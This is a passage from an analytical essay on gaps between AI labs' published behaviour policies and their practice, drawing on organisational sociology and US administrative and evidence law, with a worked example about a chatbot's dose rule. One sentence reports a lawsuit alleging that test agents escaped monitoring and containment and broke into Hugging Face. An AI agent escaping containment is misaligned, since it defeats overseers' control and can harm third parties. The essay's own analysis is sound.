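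Something similar could happen with AI testing. *Operational Agency* proposes that courts treat a lab's failure to test its own model by attacking it as evidence of negligence. If courts did this, every lab would have a reason to run such tests, but a weaker reason to act on the results. Labs would still have some reason to act, because a lab that ignored an alarming result might look worse in court than one that never ran the test.

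The structures that please outsiders often interfere with the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, as when a required curriculum doesn't suit the students. Outsiders also want incompatible things. Banning answers about drug doses would annoy the nurses who pay for a lab's model, but allowing them might alarm an attorney general.

Meyer and Rowan consider several ways an organisation could respond when outside demands conflict with its work. It could reject the demands and lose support. It could follow the rules rigidly and disappoint the people it deals with when the work suffers. It could admit that its rules don't fit, or promise to reform them, but either would concede that the present structure is bad. Decoupling avoids these problems because the organisation keeps the rule on paper and lets its staff work around it.

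The arrangement survives only if nobody looks closely. Managers therefore hand the work to professionals and leave them alone. They describe goals vaguely ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients") and avoid collecting data on results. Inspections become ceremonial, and outsiders often cooperate because accreditors and government agencies find it more predictable to accept a credential than to check the work itself.

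None of this requires fraud. Meyer and Rowan think staff usually act in good faith and coordinate informally to make things work, and they leave open whether decoupled organisations serve society worse. A teacher who quietly ignores a bad curriculum, for example, may teach well. Their article presents a theory with examples, many from schools and hospitals, so it can suggest what to look for at a lab but can't show that labs behave this way.

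The theory implies that an organisation's practice can more easily depart from its policy when its output is hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to prove that a school failed a graduate. A chatbot falls somewhere in between, because anyone can ask it for a drug dose and see whether it declines, but hardly anyone can find out whether the people it turned away were safer. Since refusals are difficult to fake, a lab's gaps are more likely to be in learning whether refusals help, which it can easily avoid doing.

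### Following the policy and missing the goal

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, gave these two kinds of gap separate names. In a policy-practice gap, the organisation doesn't do what its policy requires, as when a lab bans dose answers and its chatbot keeps giving them. In a means-ends gap, the organisation follows its policy, but the practice has little connection with the goal. This would happen if the chatbot refused every time and people then guessed their doses more dangerously.

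Bromley and Powell argue that researchers have concentrated on policy-practice gaps while means-ends gaps have become more common and more consequential. Demands for transparency make it harder for an organisation to ignore its published policy, but they don't make it clearer whether the policy works. Bromley and Powell say that organisations with means-ends gaps grow more complex, divert resources from their core goals and keep reforming themselves. A lab might revise its rules every few months because it can't tell which ones help, or because its models keep changing, so frequent revision is only weak evidence of a means-ends gap.

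California's lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face alleges a gap between policy and practice. If OpenAI monitored and contained its tests as it had described and the agents escaped anyway, the gap was between means and ends. The break-in could have happened either way, so only evidence about the monitoring and containment can show which gap it was.

American healthcare offers a clearer case of a means-ends gap. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe a machine-learning model for allocating care to high-risk patients. It used each patient's healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than other Americans with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried explicitly about bias and still missed this. Kroll and colleagues warn that the wrong incentives can lead people to do risk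 management for its own sake, without reducing any risk.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about the labs themselves, contending that a lab could complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had documented erosion in its booster seals, but NASA took each safe flight as evidence that the next would be safe. Boeing's 737 MAX passed a certification process in which Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis. Barkett and colleagues see the same patterns in labs that treat a launch without incident as proof of safety, and that write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks. The resemblance is worrying, but the paper's three well-documented disasters show only how organisations drift and, as Barkett and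 colleagues acknowledge, not how often drift ends in failure.

### Plans that companies announced and never carried out

The best measurements of the gap between policy and practice come from research on executive pay. In the 1980s, shareholders of large American companies complained that executives answered to nobody. Some companies responded with long-term incentive plans, which reward executives only if the company meets performance targets over several years. A company could announce such a plan without ever making an award under it.

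Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted such plans but made little or no use of them. This was more common where the chief executive was powerful or the company had been doing badly. Early adopters were more likely to make serious use of their plans, while later ones may have wanted mainly to look accountable. If labs behave similarly, a safety measure deserves more suspicion when a lab adopts it after it has become standard in the industry, because by then the lab would stand out for not having it.

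*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) examines how investors reacted to 197 new plans, 102 of which companies never implemented. It measures each reaction by the excess return, which is the stock's actual return minus the return expected from similar stocks over the same days. In the two days around the announcement, the excess return averaged 2.13% for the plans that companies never implemented and 1.85% for the ones they did. Investors apparently could not tell the two groups apart, and the gains had not disappeared a year later.

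It made more difference whether the company told shareholders that the plan would align executives' interests with theirs.

| Average two-day excess return | With this explanation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans the company implemented | 2.15% (44 plans) | 1.44% (51 plans) |
| Plans it never implemented | 2.83% (53 plans) | 1.37% (49 plans) |

Share prices rose most for plans that companies explained and never implemented. The explanation also didn't help predict whether a company would implement its plan. Companies failed to implement 53 of the 97 plans they explained in this way and 49 of the 100 others. Someone reading a lab's announcement on the day it comes out is in much the same position as investors in those companies were. A well-written safety rationale may be true, but it isn't evidence that the lab will follow through.

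Over the following three years, the companies that adopted the empty plans were less likely to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair, or to raise the proportion of outside directors. Either change would have reduced the chief executive's power. Westphal and Zajac conclude that a plan can relieve the pressure for reform without being used. A behaviour policy that a lab ignores could have a similar effect if it persuaded legislators that they didn't need to act.

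*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) studies share buybacks. A buyback plan authorises a company to buy a stated number of its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders, but it sets no date for the purchases. The 412 companies in the study adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. In an average year they bought only about 9% of the shares available under a plan. They bought less if the chief executive had more power over the board, for example because most directors had joined after the chief executive. They also bought less if they shared directors with other companies that had not followed through on their plans, which suggests that executives learn from one another that they can get away with not following through.

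The effect of the chief executive's power was statistically significant but small. An increase of one standard deviation in power was associated with a drop of about 0.4 percentage points in yearly purchases. Companies can also have innocent reasons for not buying shares, such as a price war or an unexpected lawsuit. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events should not be systematically more common at companies with powerful chief executives. Their reply is fair, but the pattern is only visible across hundreds of companies. There are only a handful of large AI labs, so nobody can use this method to explain why one of them didn't follow a particular policy.

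Legal pressure can produce the same result as pressure from shareholders. Westphal and Zajac mention Edelman and colleagues' 1991 case study of a small liberal arts college. The college's affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements, but kept discretion over whom the college hired and promoted.

### Faking it or muddling through

Executives who announce a plan and never use it may be deceiving people, but some gaps between policy and practice are unintended. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies in seven industries, grouped in matched pairs and threes. Each group had at least one company that put its social responsibility policies into practice and at least one that did so only partly or inconsistently. Between late 2005 and early 2007, the researchers held 169 interviews with executives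 and 190 with outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and union officials.

Crilly and colleagues found that gaps between policy and practice arose in different ways under different pressures. Where managers knew far more about the company's practices than outsiders did, they responded deliberately, and whether they faked compliance depended on how they saw their interests. As an example, Crilly and colleagues cite an earlier Christian Aid report that British American Tobacco had formal health and safety policies while labourers in Brazil and Kenya worked without protective clothing. Where outsiders wanted conflicting things, managers in different parts of the company tended to improvise, and the outcome depended on how far they agreed about what outsiders expected of them.

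AI labs face both conditions. They know much more than outsiders about their own tests, and they face conflicting demands from parents, doctors, paying customers and attorneys general. A lab could create a gap between policy and practice on doses without meaning to. One team might write a rule against calculating doses for children, while another trains the model on conversations that reward complete answers and a third adds a filter to the phone app but forgets the website. Most of the reasons OpenAI gives for its models' departures from the Model Spec, such as training that lags behind a revision, also describe unintended gaps, but a lab whose policy was only for show could give the same reasons.

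A company's attitude to inspection may help to distinguish faking from muddling. Crilly and colleagues argue that secrecy can harm even the company that benefits from it, because potential partners can't tell whether to trust it. Managers who expect to gain from complying may therefore let outsiders in or seek independent certification. A lab that gives critics access to its tests is probably not faking, though it could still be muddling. The inference is fairly plausible, but the study behind it covered only 17 companies, none of them an AI lab, and the researchers chose them because they differed in how far they implemented their policies.

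### What ethics staff reported before 2025

Two interview studies examined technology companies before the current wave of lawsuits. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. Product teams were usually friendly to ethics staff and said they wanted to help. But the companies organised work around product launches, so a concern that might delay a launch tended to go unaddressed. The companies also rewarded measurable results, and a harm that didn't happen is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. Employees who raised problems anyway took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

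These accounts fit Meyer and Rowan's theory well, since the companies had visible ethics teams whose advice often had little effect. But many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues contacted refused to take part because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so those who agreed may not have been typical. The companies also had at least about 6,000 employees each, so they did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were smaller then.

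Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure doesn't measure what share of recommendations went unimplemented, because it would include an auditor who had made fifty and seen one ignored.

The other study, *Minimum Viable Ethics* by Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), drew on interviews with 26 professionals in the United States. They had often made their documents, tools and review procedures a standard part of releasing a product, but these procedures frequently failed to change the product itself because ethics staff had no authority over it. They could persuade product teams by arguing that regulation required a change or that it would improve the product. Other concerns had little effect, which is why Ahlawat and colleagues call the result a "minimum viable ethics".

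The motive behind a policy can be hard to judge from outside. Suppose a safety researcher at a lab has wanted a careful rule on children's doses for a year, and managers agree only when the researcher points out that a family has just sued. The managers adopted the rule because of liability, but the idea came from someone who wanted to protect children. An outsider who saw only the dates would probably guess that the lawyers had thought of it.

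### Evidence that a lab is serious

Westphal and Zajac could separate real incentive plans from empty ones because a real plan cost the company something. Outsiders could look for a similar sign at a lab. Suppose the lab announces that its model will give only doses it has checked against a reliable source.

To follow this rule, the lab would need pharmacists to write test questions and engineers to retrain the model, so a budget or a team of known size would be some evidence that it was serious. That evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a lab can also hire experts for show. Meyer and Rowan note that companies find it useful to employ economists even if nobody reads, understands or believes their analyses.

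Somebody would also have to be responsible for the rule and have the power to hold back a model that broke it. The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed mostly lacked that power. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) lists advisory committees without a veto and ethical principles without enforcement as examples of symbolic governance. His theory is untested and mainly concerns organisations that buy AI from others, but a committee that can't stop a launch is no more useful at a lab. Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report to managers who are insulated from launch deadlines, and that companies answer safety objections in writing. Written answers would also leave a record that a court or an auditor could find.

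Measured outcomes are the best guide to a means-ends gap, provided that the lab measures the right thing. By counting how often the model checks a dose before giving it, the lab learns whether the model follows the rule. To learn whether the rule makes anyone safer, the lab would have to find out what people did next, perhaps by following up with volunteers who had asked about a dose.

A lab can enforce a usage policy by closing customers' accounts, but to enforce a behaviour policy it has to correct its own product or withdraw it from sale. The penalty for a breach would then fall on the lab or its managers, such as a delayed launch or a lost bonus. The Meta settlement goes further than any voluntary policy on this point, because an independent auditor would look for breaches and a court could act on them.

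Outsiders usually depend on the lab for most of this evidence, and a lab may have budgets and owners without publishing anything about them. These signs are therefore most useful to those who can demand answers, such as a regulator, a large customer or a state negotiating a settlement.

### What a gap can't show

A determined sceptic can fit almost any evidence into the theory. They can say that the policy is for show if the model breaks the rule, and that the rule misses its goal if the model follows it. They can also say that a lab is hiding something if it refuses inspection, and staging a ceremony if it invites inspectors. Westphal and Zajac avoided this problem by measuring implementation as the share of available stock that a company bought, since a high share would have shown that the company had followed through. Outsiders could set a similar test for AI labs. OpenAI's models usually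 take time to catch up with its Model Spec, so a critic could announce in advance that a new rule will count as decoupled if the model still breaks it in at least a fifth of test questions after six months, and accept that the lab has followed through if the model does better.

A company can adopt a policy for show and later put it into practice, which sociologists call recoupling. Ali and colleagues describe how employees can bring this about by building alliances and persuading coworkers. A published policy probably helps them, since they can ask for money to do what the company has already promised. But recoupling may not happen even after many years. Ahlawat and colleagues describe how corporate privacy work grew from scattered efforts into internal audits and chief privacy officers. Yet Waldman, whom they cite, concludes that companies constrain their privacy staff so tightly that the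 work ends up serving surveillance. Anyone who judges a policy to be for show should therefore date that judgment, and someone should check it again later.

Practice can also change before policy does. In the spring, a lab might train its model to decline questions about doses, then publish the rule in the autumn, after a family has sued. The announcement would change nothing for users, and its main value might be in court. But anyone who tested the model in the autumn would find that it followed the policy, and might think the announcement had changed its behavior. They would need a record of the model's answers from before the announcement to see that it hadn't.

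The most serious limitation is that neither a gap between policy and practice nor the absence of one shows why a lab adopted the policy. A gap may come from disorganization, and a lab that bans answers about doses purely to avoid lawsuits has every reason to enforce the ban. It would fund staff, put someone in charge, count the refusals and correct every lapse. The only sign of a serious policy it would lack is a measure of whether users were safer.

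Legal exposure can lead a company to change its practice or only its written policy, depending on the legal standard. If courts accept the existence of a procedure as proof of care, companies have a reason to have the procedure but not necessarily to follow it, as with the No Smoking sign. Under strict liability, having a procedure is no defence, so a company benefits only by causing fewer injuries traceable to it. Under consumer-protection law, a mismatch between a published rule and the product can itself be an offence.

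A lab can close the gap between its policy and its practice by promising less. If it publishes no rule on doses, it can't break one. Anyone who judged labs only by this gap would therefore rate it above a rival that made an ambitious promise and kept it four times out of five, even though users might well be safer with the rival.

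## The view that a policy change should be judged by the reasons given for it

A lab can follow its own rule even if the rule is bad. One way to judge the rule itself is to look at the reasons the lab gave for adopting it. American courts have reviewed government agencies' decisions this way since the 1940s. They ask whether officials gave reasons when they acted and whether those reasons connect the evidence to the decision, but seldom what the officials privately wanted. Lawyers call the duty to give such reasons "reasoned explanation."

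No court reviews behaviour policies this way, but anyone can ask the same questions about a lab's announcement. The answers help to show whether the lab has justified a change, but they don't establish its motive or how the change will affect users. Still, a lab that explains itself well gives outsiders more to check.

### Reasons have to come with the decision

The courts' rule about timing comes from a dispute over shares. In 1937 the managers of Federal Water Service Corporation, which owned utilities, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve a reorganisation. While the SEC considered one plan after another, the managers bought 12,407 preferred shares, which would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud, but it approved the plan only on condition that the managers gave up these shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest.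 It said it was applying principles that courts had already laid down for people in positions of trust.

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court found that courts had laid down no such principle for company managers. The SEC also defended its order by arguing that managers control the timing of a reorganisation, and that its long experience of such cases justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that the SEC might have been able to make a rule on that basis, but the SEC had not given that reason when it issued the order. Because Congress had entrusted the judgment to the SEC, the Court refused to uphold the order for a reason the SEC had not adopted, and sent the case back.

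The Court applied the same rule to an immigration programme in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The programme, DACA, let about 700,000 people who had arrived in the United States as children stay and work for renewable two-year periods. In September 2017 the Attorney General advised that it was unlawful, and the next day the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, ended it for that reason. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in Duke's explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memo with several new reasons for ending it.

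The Court refused to consider the new reasons because they were after-the-fact, meaning first offered once the decision was under attack. Nielsen could have explained Duke's original reasons more fully, or made a new decision on new grounds, but she did neither. One purpose of the rule against such reasons is to give the public confidence that an agency's reasons are more than "convenient litigating positions".

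### How an explanation can fail

Since 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act has required courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading account of what those words mean comes from a case about car safety. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people without any action on their part. Its safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. But by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and drivers could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. NHTSA decided that it could no longer predict much benefit from a rule that would cost about $1 billion, and withdrew it.

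In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held unanimously that NHTSA had not justified dropping the whole rule. If detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA could have required airbags, which it still considered effective. The Court found that the agency's statement never discussed that option. Lawyers defending the withdrawal suggested reasons for rejecting an airbag requirement, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the Court dismissed these because they were offered only after the decision.

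The Court also found, by five votes to four, that NHTSA had dismissed the belts too quickly. The agency had not considered that a driver who reattaches an automatic belt is protected on every later trip until someone detaches it, so laziness would favour wearing it. The dissenters thought that the agency had adequately explained why a small increase in belt use wasn't worth the cost. Readers who apply the test to a lab's announcement will sometimes disagree in the same way.

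*State Farm* lists four ways an agency's explanation normally fails. The agency may have relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignored an important aspect of the problem. Its explanation may contradict its own evidence, or be too implausible to attribute to expertise or an honest difference of view. Pierce (2026), a law professor, says one of the two reasons NHTSA lost was that it neglected an alternative.

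Duke's decision to end DACA failed partly because the reason she gave covered only part of it. The legal objection concerned recipients' eligibility for benefits such as work permits, but she also ended their protection from deportation without explaining why.

Eidelson, another legal scholar, calls Duke's account a "buck-passing explanation". Duke presented the decision as something the law required, although much of it was her own choice. A lab could do the same by blaming a new statute for a total ban when the statute requires only a warning.

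### Admitting a change of course

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, used to treat a single passing swear word as too minor to act on. In 2004 it announced a stricter policy after the singer Bono swore once at the Golden Globe Awards. It then found that two earlier Fox broadcasts, with remarks by Cher and Nicole Richie, had also been indecent, but it imposed no fines. An appeals court ruled that the FCC should have explained why its old reasons no longer held and why the new policy was at least as good.

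The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009). It held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and that it has good reasons for the new policy, but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency owes a fuller explanation if its new factual findings contradict the old ones, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

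The Court did not require the FCC to prove that swearing on television harms children, because nobody could run a controlled experiment that exposed some children to it and shielded others. The Court distinguished such proof from evidence that an agency could easily get. A lab can readily test thousands of its own model's answers, so it has little excuse for announcing a safety improvement without an error rate. The lab would find it harder to learn what people do after the model refuses their requests.

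The latest major ruling on changes of position is *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to authorise some flavoured e-cigarette products. An appeals court found that the FDA had pulled a "surprise switcheroo" by judging the applications on criteria that its earlier guidance had not led companies to expect. The Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside. According to the National Law Review, the appeals court had been too eager to read a definite position into ambiguous guidance full of caveats. But the FDA had also ignored marketing plans that the companies submitted, and the Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider whether that error mattered.

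The ruling shows that the test is weaker when an agency's policy is vague, because the agency has less to admit. The same is true of labs. If a lab's rule said only that the model should take care with medical questions, the lab could go from giving doses to refusing them and truthfully say that its policy had not changed. To catch such a change, outsiders have to compare the model's answers as well as the written rules.

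The Court also said that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025). By analogy, a clinic that built a tool because the published rule allowed dose answers would have a fair complaint when the rule changed, and a much stronger one than a clinic that had broken the lab's usage policy and hoped nobody would notice.

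### Hidden motives and contrived reasons

Courts rarely question whether an agency's stated reason is its real one, but they did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau predicted that the question would cut responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%. The Supreme Court found that the evidence for this prediction was inconclusive, that Ross had weighed the risk, and that his decision was reasonable.

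Internal documents cast doubt on his explanation. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing suggested that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". Staff tried and failed to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department to request the question, and Ross himself eventually contacted the Attorney General. The Justice Department's civil rights staff then made the request, with a lot of help from Ross's department, and turned down an offer to discuss other ways of getting the data.

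The Court concluded, by five votes to four, that Ross's only stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and sent the decision back to his department. The reason was a pretext, as this report uses the term, because it did not drive the decision. Chief Justice Roberts, borrowing an earlier judge's phrase, wrote that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free".

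Under the same opinion, a court can't reject an agency's stated reason just because the agency may also have had unstated ones, and Roberts accepted that politics and public relations routinely influence decisions. In *Fox*, Justice Scalia remarked that pressure from Congress had spurred the FCC's change of policy, and the FCC still won. If courts treated labs the same way, a lab that changed its dose rule after a lawsuit could defend the change on safety grounds, even if it also hoped to avoid more lawsuits. But the safety reason would have to be real, not one that staff looked for after managers had decided.

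Courts can therefore reject a decision without finding a bad motive. In the DACA case, four of the five justices who held that Duke had acted arbitrarily also found no plausible sign that prejudice had motivated her. The fifth, Justice Sotomayor, did not join that part of the opinion. Discrimination law has separate tests for hidden motives, based on evidence such as timing and unequal treatment.

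The census case also needed an unusual amount of evidence. The government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record. Outsiders who read a lab's announcement have no such record, so they can usually judge whether the stated reason is good but not whether it is the real one.

### Six questions for a lab's notice

Law students learn the *State Farm* tests as a set of questions. Yeatman's *Taking a Hard Look at DHS v. Regents* lists them, then describes the growing importance of reliance. With some changes, outsiders can ask a lab the same questions that courts ask.

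1. Does the lab admit that it is changing the rule? Words such as "clarify" can conceal a reversal.
2. What evidence does it cite? An error rate or a set of incidents would count, but a statement of the lab's values would not.
3. Does the lab connect that evidence to this rule? Evidence about children's doses doesn't support a rule about everyone's.
4. Which alternatives did it weigh? It should at least have considered a narrower version of the same rule.
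5. Who relied on the old rule, and what will happen to them?
6. Did the lab give the reason at the time, or only after someone attacked the change?

The list leaves out whether an agency considered factors that Congress ruled out, because Congress has not told labs which goals their behaviour policies should serve. OpenAI's Model Spec includes legal protection among its goals, so OpenAI could openly cite it as a reason for a change, and users could then judge that reason for themselves.

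Suppose that a lab's model has been calculating medicine doses for people of all ages. A week after a family sues, the lab stops it from calculating doses for children under 12. The lab could announce this in a short notice:

> We are always working to make our assistant safer. Today we are clarifying our guidance on medication questions, as part of our commitment to responsible health information. Please consult a professional about your individual needs.

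It could also announce the same change in more detail:

> We are training our model to stop calculating medicine doses for children under 12, although it will still repeat the dose printed on the package. In March, pharmacists checked 10,000 of its answers about doses and found 50 dangerously wrong. Of those, 46 were among the 1,000 answers about children under 12. We tried having the model ask for the child's weight and the strength of the medicine first, but 20 answers in 1,000 were still dangerously wrong. We decided not to refuse all dose questions, because errors about older patients were rare. Clinics that use these calculations and check them by hand will keep access for 60 days while they find another tool. We do not yet know what parents will do instead, so we will survey volunteers and publish the results in October.

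A parent who read the short notice would not learn that the model will now refuse to calculate a toddler's dose. The lab calls the change a clarification and cites no evidence for the rule. It doesn't mention alternatives or anyone who relied on the old answers. The lab may still have had excellent reasons, since it could already have had the pharmacists' results when it published the notice.

If the lab produced those results only six months later, in answer to criticism, a court applying the standard it uses for agencies would normally disregard them. Outsiders don't need to be that strict, because they can't send the decision back for a better explanation and mainly want to know whether the rule is good. A test report reliably dated before the change would at least show that the lab had the evidence in time. If the lab ran the test afterwards, the results could still support keeping the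 rule, but they couldn't have been the reason for adopting it.

The detailed notice does much better. The error rate was 4.6% for children under 12 and about 0.04% for everyone else, which supports limiting the rule to young children. The lab also tested a milder measure and reported how well it worked. Assuming parents would have followed the model's answers, refusing is safer than the milder measure only if fewer than 2% of the parents the model turns away go on to give a dangerous dose. The lab admits that it doesn't know how often parents will get the dose wrong without the model, and it promises to find out. That is reasonable in the circumstances, but the rule could still turn out to be harmful.

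Neither notice mentions the lawsuit. By the standard of the census case, this omission would not count against the detailed notice if the pharmacists' findings really did lead to the change. Suppose a court later released emails showing that managers had chosen the rule in February and ordered the tests to justify it. The stated reason would then be a pretext, but the 46 dangerous answers would still be dangerous. Someone deciding whether to trust the lab should care a great deal about the emails, while a parent deciding whether to use the model for a child's dose should care more about the errors.

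### Earlier attempts with online platforms

People were applying ideas from public law to private platforms before chatbots became popular. Facebook set up an Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, to review its decisions about what users could post. In May 2021 the board upheld the company's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected to making it indefinite, a penalty not found in Facebook's published rules. The board gave the company six months to reconsider and justify whatever penalty it chose. Facebook settled on two years and published rules for similar cases.

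The board had done roughly what the Supreme Court did with the census question, and a private company went along with it. But Facebook had created and paid for the board, and could decide how much to tell it. The board asked 46 questions in the Trump case, and Facebook declined to answer seven of them at all, including some about how the platform's design had affected the visibility of Trump's posts.

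Evelyn Douek, a law professor, argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that reviewing individual decisions misses the more important choices, which a company makes earlier, when it writes its rules, designs its software and decides which kinds of mistake it would prefer to make. Large platforms make millions of decisions about posts, many automatically, and some will always be wrong. Douek therefore wants regulators to hold platforms accountable for their systems as a whole. Her proposals include annual plans, reports on whether companies followed them, and outside checks on quality. She would also separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying.

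Her argument fits chatbots well. A screenshot of one refusal is little help in judging a dose rule that will affect millions of conversations. When the lab writes the rule, it chooses between giving some people wrong doses and turning away some people it could have helped. To answer the six questions, the lab would have to explain that choice. The questions are much weaker than what Douek proposes, because readers, unlike a regulator, can't demand the lab's records. Annual plans could also become the kind of ceremony that Meyer and Rowan described, in which companies file good documents that have little to do with their work.

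### Labs are not agencies

An agency uses power Congress gave it, often over people who can't avoid it, whereas a lab sells a product, and a user who dislikes its rules can try a competitor. It isn't obvious that a lab owes anyone an explanation for declining to answer medical questions, any more than a bookshop has to explain why it stopped selling medical textbooks.

The best answer, I think, would rest on what the lab itself has claimed.

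A lab that calls a change a safety improvement is making a factual claim, and people can reasonably ask for evidence before they believe it. This argument covers only changes that a lab presents as safety measures. A lab that said it had stopped answering because it didn't want to be sued would have no safety claim to defend.

A law that forced labs to explain their rules might also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. California does require large AI developers to justify material changes to their safety frameworks, but not to their behaviour policies.

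Without a court, nobody can order a lab to hand over 12,000 pages or to reconsider a poorly explained rule. Outsiders can only trust the lab less. That may matter to a hospital choosing between two models, or to a legislator deciding whether voluntary policies are enough, but most users will never read the notice.

### Lawyers can write good reasons

A more troubling objection is that a skilled lawyer can write a convincing explanation for almost any decision. Justice Black made a similar point in his dissent in *Chenery*. He thought the SEC's reasons were already clear, and complained that the Court was only requiring the agency "to use more words".

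The later history of the case supports him. The D.C. Circuit's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission* records that when the SEC heard the case again, nobody presented new evidence and the SEC reaffirmed its order in February 1945. In the second *SEC v. Chenery Corp*, decided in 1947, the Supreme Court noted that the SEC had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". This time the Court upheld the order, and the managers lost their shares despite their earlier win.

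Other agencies did not carry out their original decisions with new reasons. After *State Farm*, the Department of Transportation issued a new rule in 1984 that required automatic protection unless enough states passed seatbelt laws. The government gave up on the citizenship question, partly because it had run out of time to print the census forms. DACA outlasted the administration that had tried to end it. These four famous cases show that a demand for better reasons sometimes changes the result, but they can't show how often.

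Specific, dated evidence deserves more weight than good prose, because a lawyer can write a paragraph about alternatives in an afternoon but can't honestly produce a pharmacists' test from last March if nobody ran one. The explanations of incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac studied described what a plan was meant to achieve, much as the short notice does, but gave investors little to verify.

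Even real evidence can mislead if the lab chooses what to publish. It might run ten tests and report only the one that supports its rule. Publishing the test questions would help, because outsiders could run the tests themselves. A lab that wanted people to check its reasons would release the questions before the change took effect, while the old model was still available.

### Why a lab may say little

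A lab may keep a notice short because of legal advice rather than a lack of reasons. A company can lose attorney-client privilege by revealing what its lawyers told it, so a lab is unlikely to publish its lawyers' advice about a dose rule, even if the advice was mostly about protecting children.

The Supreme Court said in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a lab can't hide its model's error rate just by telling a lawyer about it. But a separate protection covers material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. If the lab's lawyers ordered the pharmacists' test after the family complained, the report might qualify, and publishing the results could put that protection at risk.

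Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods report in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that after a data breach, lawyers often tell the investigators they hire not to recommend improvements, and sometimes not to write a report at all, in case a plaintiff gets hold of what they write. If AI labs behave similarly, they may have less written evidence about their own failures than outsiders assume.

A lab's own statements can also become evidence against it. The hearsay rule, which keeps many out-of-court statements away from juries, generally doesn't stop a plaintiff from quoting the company being sued. If a lab reported that 46 of 1,000 answers about young children were dangerously wrong, a family whose child was harmed by a wrong dose could use that figure to help argue that the harm was foreseeable.

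Promises carry a different risk. If the lab announces that its model will no longer calculate doses for young children and the model sometimes still does, a state could call the announcement deceptive. In the detailed notice, the lab says only that it is "training" the model to decline, which is more accurate and easier to defend. Saying nothing also carries some risk, because an omission can be deceptive under Florida's definition, and a company that knows about a danger may have a duty to warn people.

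### Using a safety fix against its maker

A lab might also worry that changing its rule will look like an admission of fault. American evidence law partly protects companies from this. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a plaintiff from using it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that a company may improve a product that was not defective, so the improvement proves little. It put more weight on a second reason, that admitting such evidence could discourage companies from making things safer.

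The protection has limits. A plaintiff can still use the change for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness. If the lab told the court that it could not have stopped its model from calculating doses, the family could point out that it did so a week after they sued. The rule also covers only changes made after the plaintiff was hurt. A lab that fixed its model in May could keep the fix out of a case about an injury in April, but not one in June. In the June case, the plaintiff might use the fix to show that the lab already knew about the problem.

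California's rule is narrower. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using later precautions only to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), a man injured in an off-road vehicle blamed its aluminium gearbox. The company later switched to malleable iron, which is stronger. California's Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch because the man's claim was for strict liability, not negligence.

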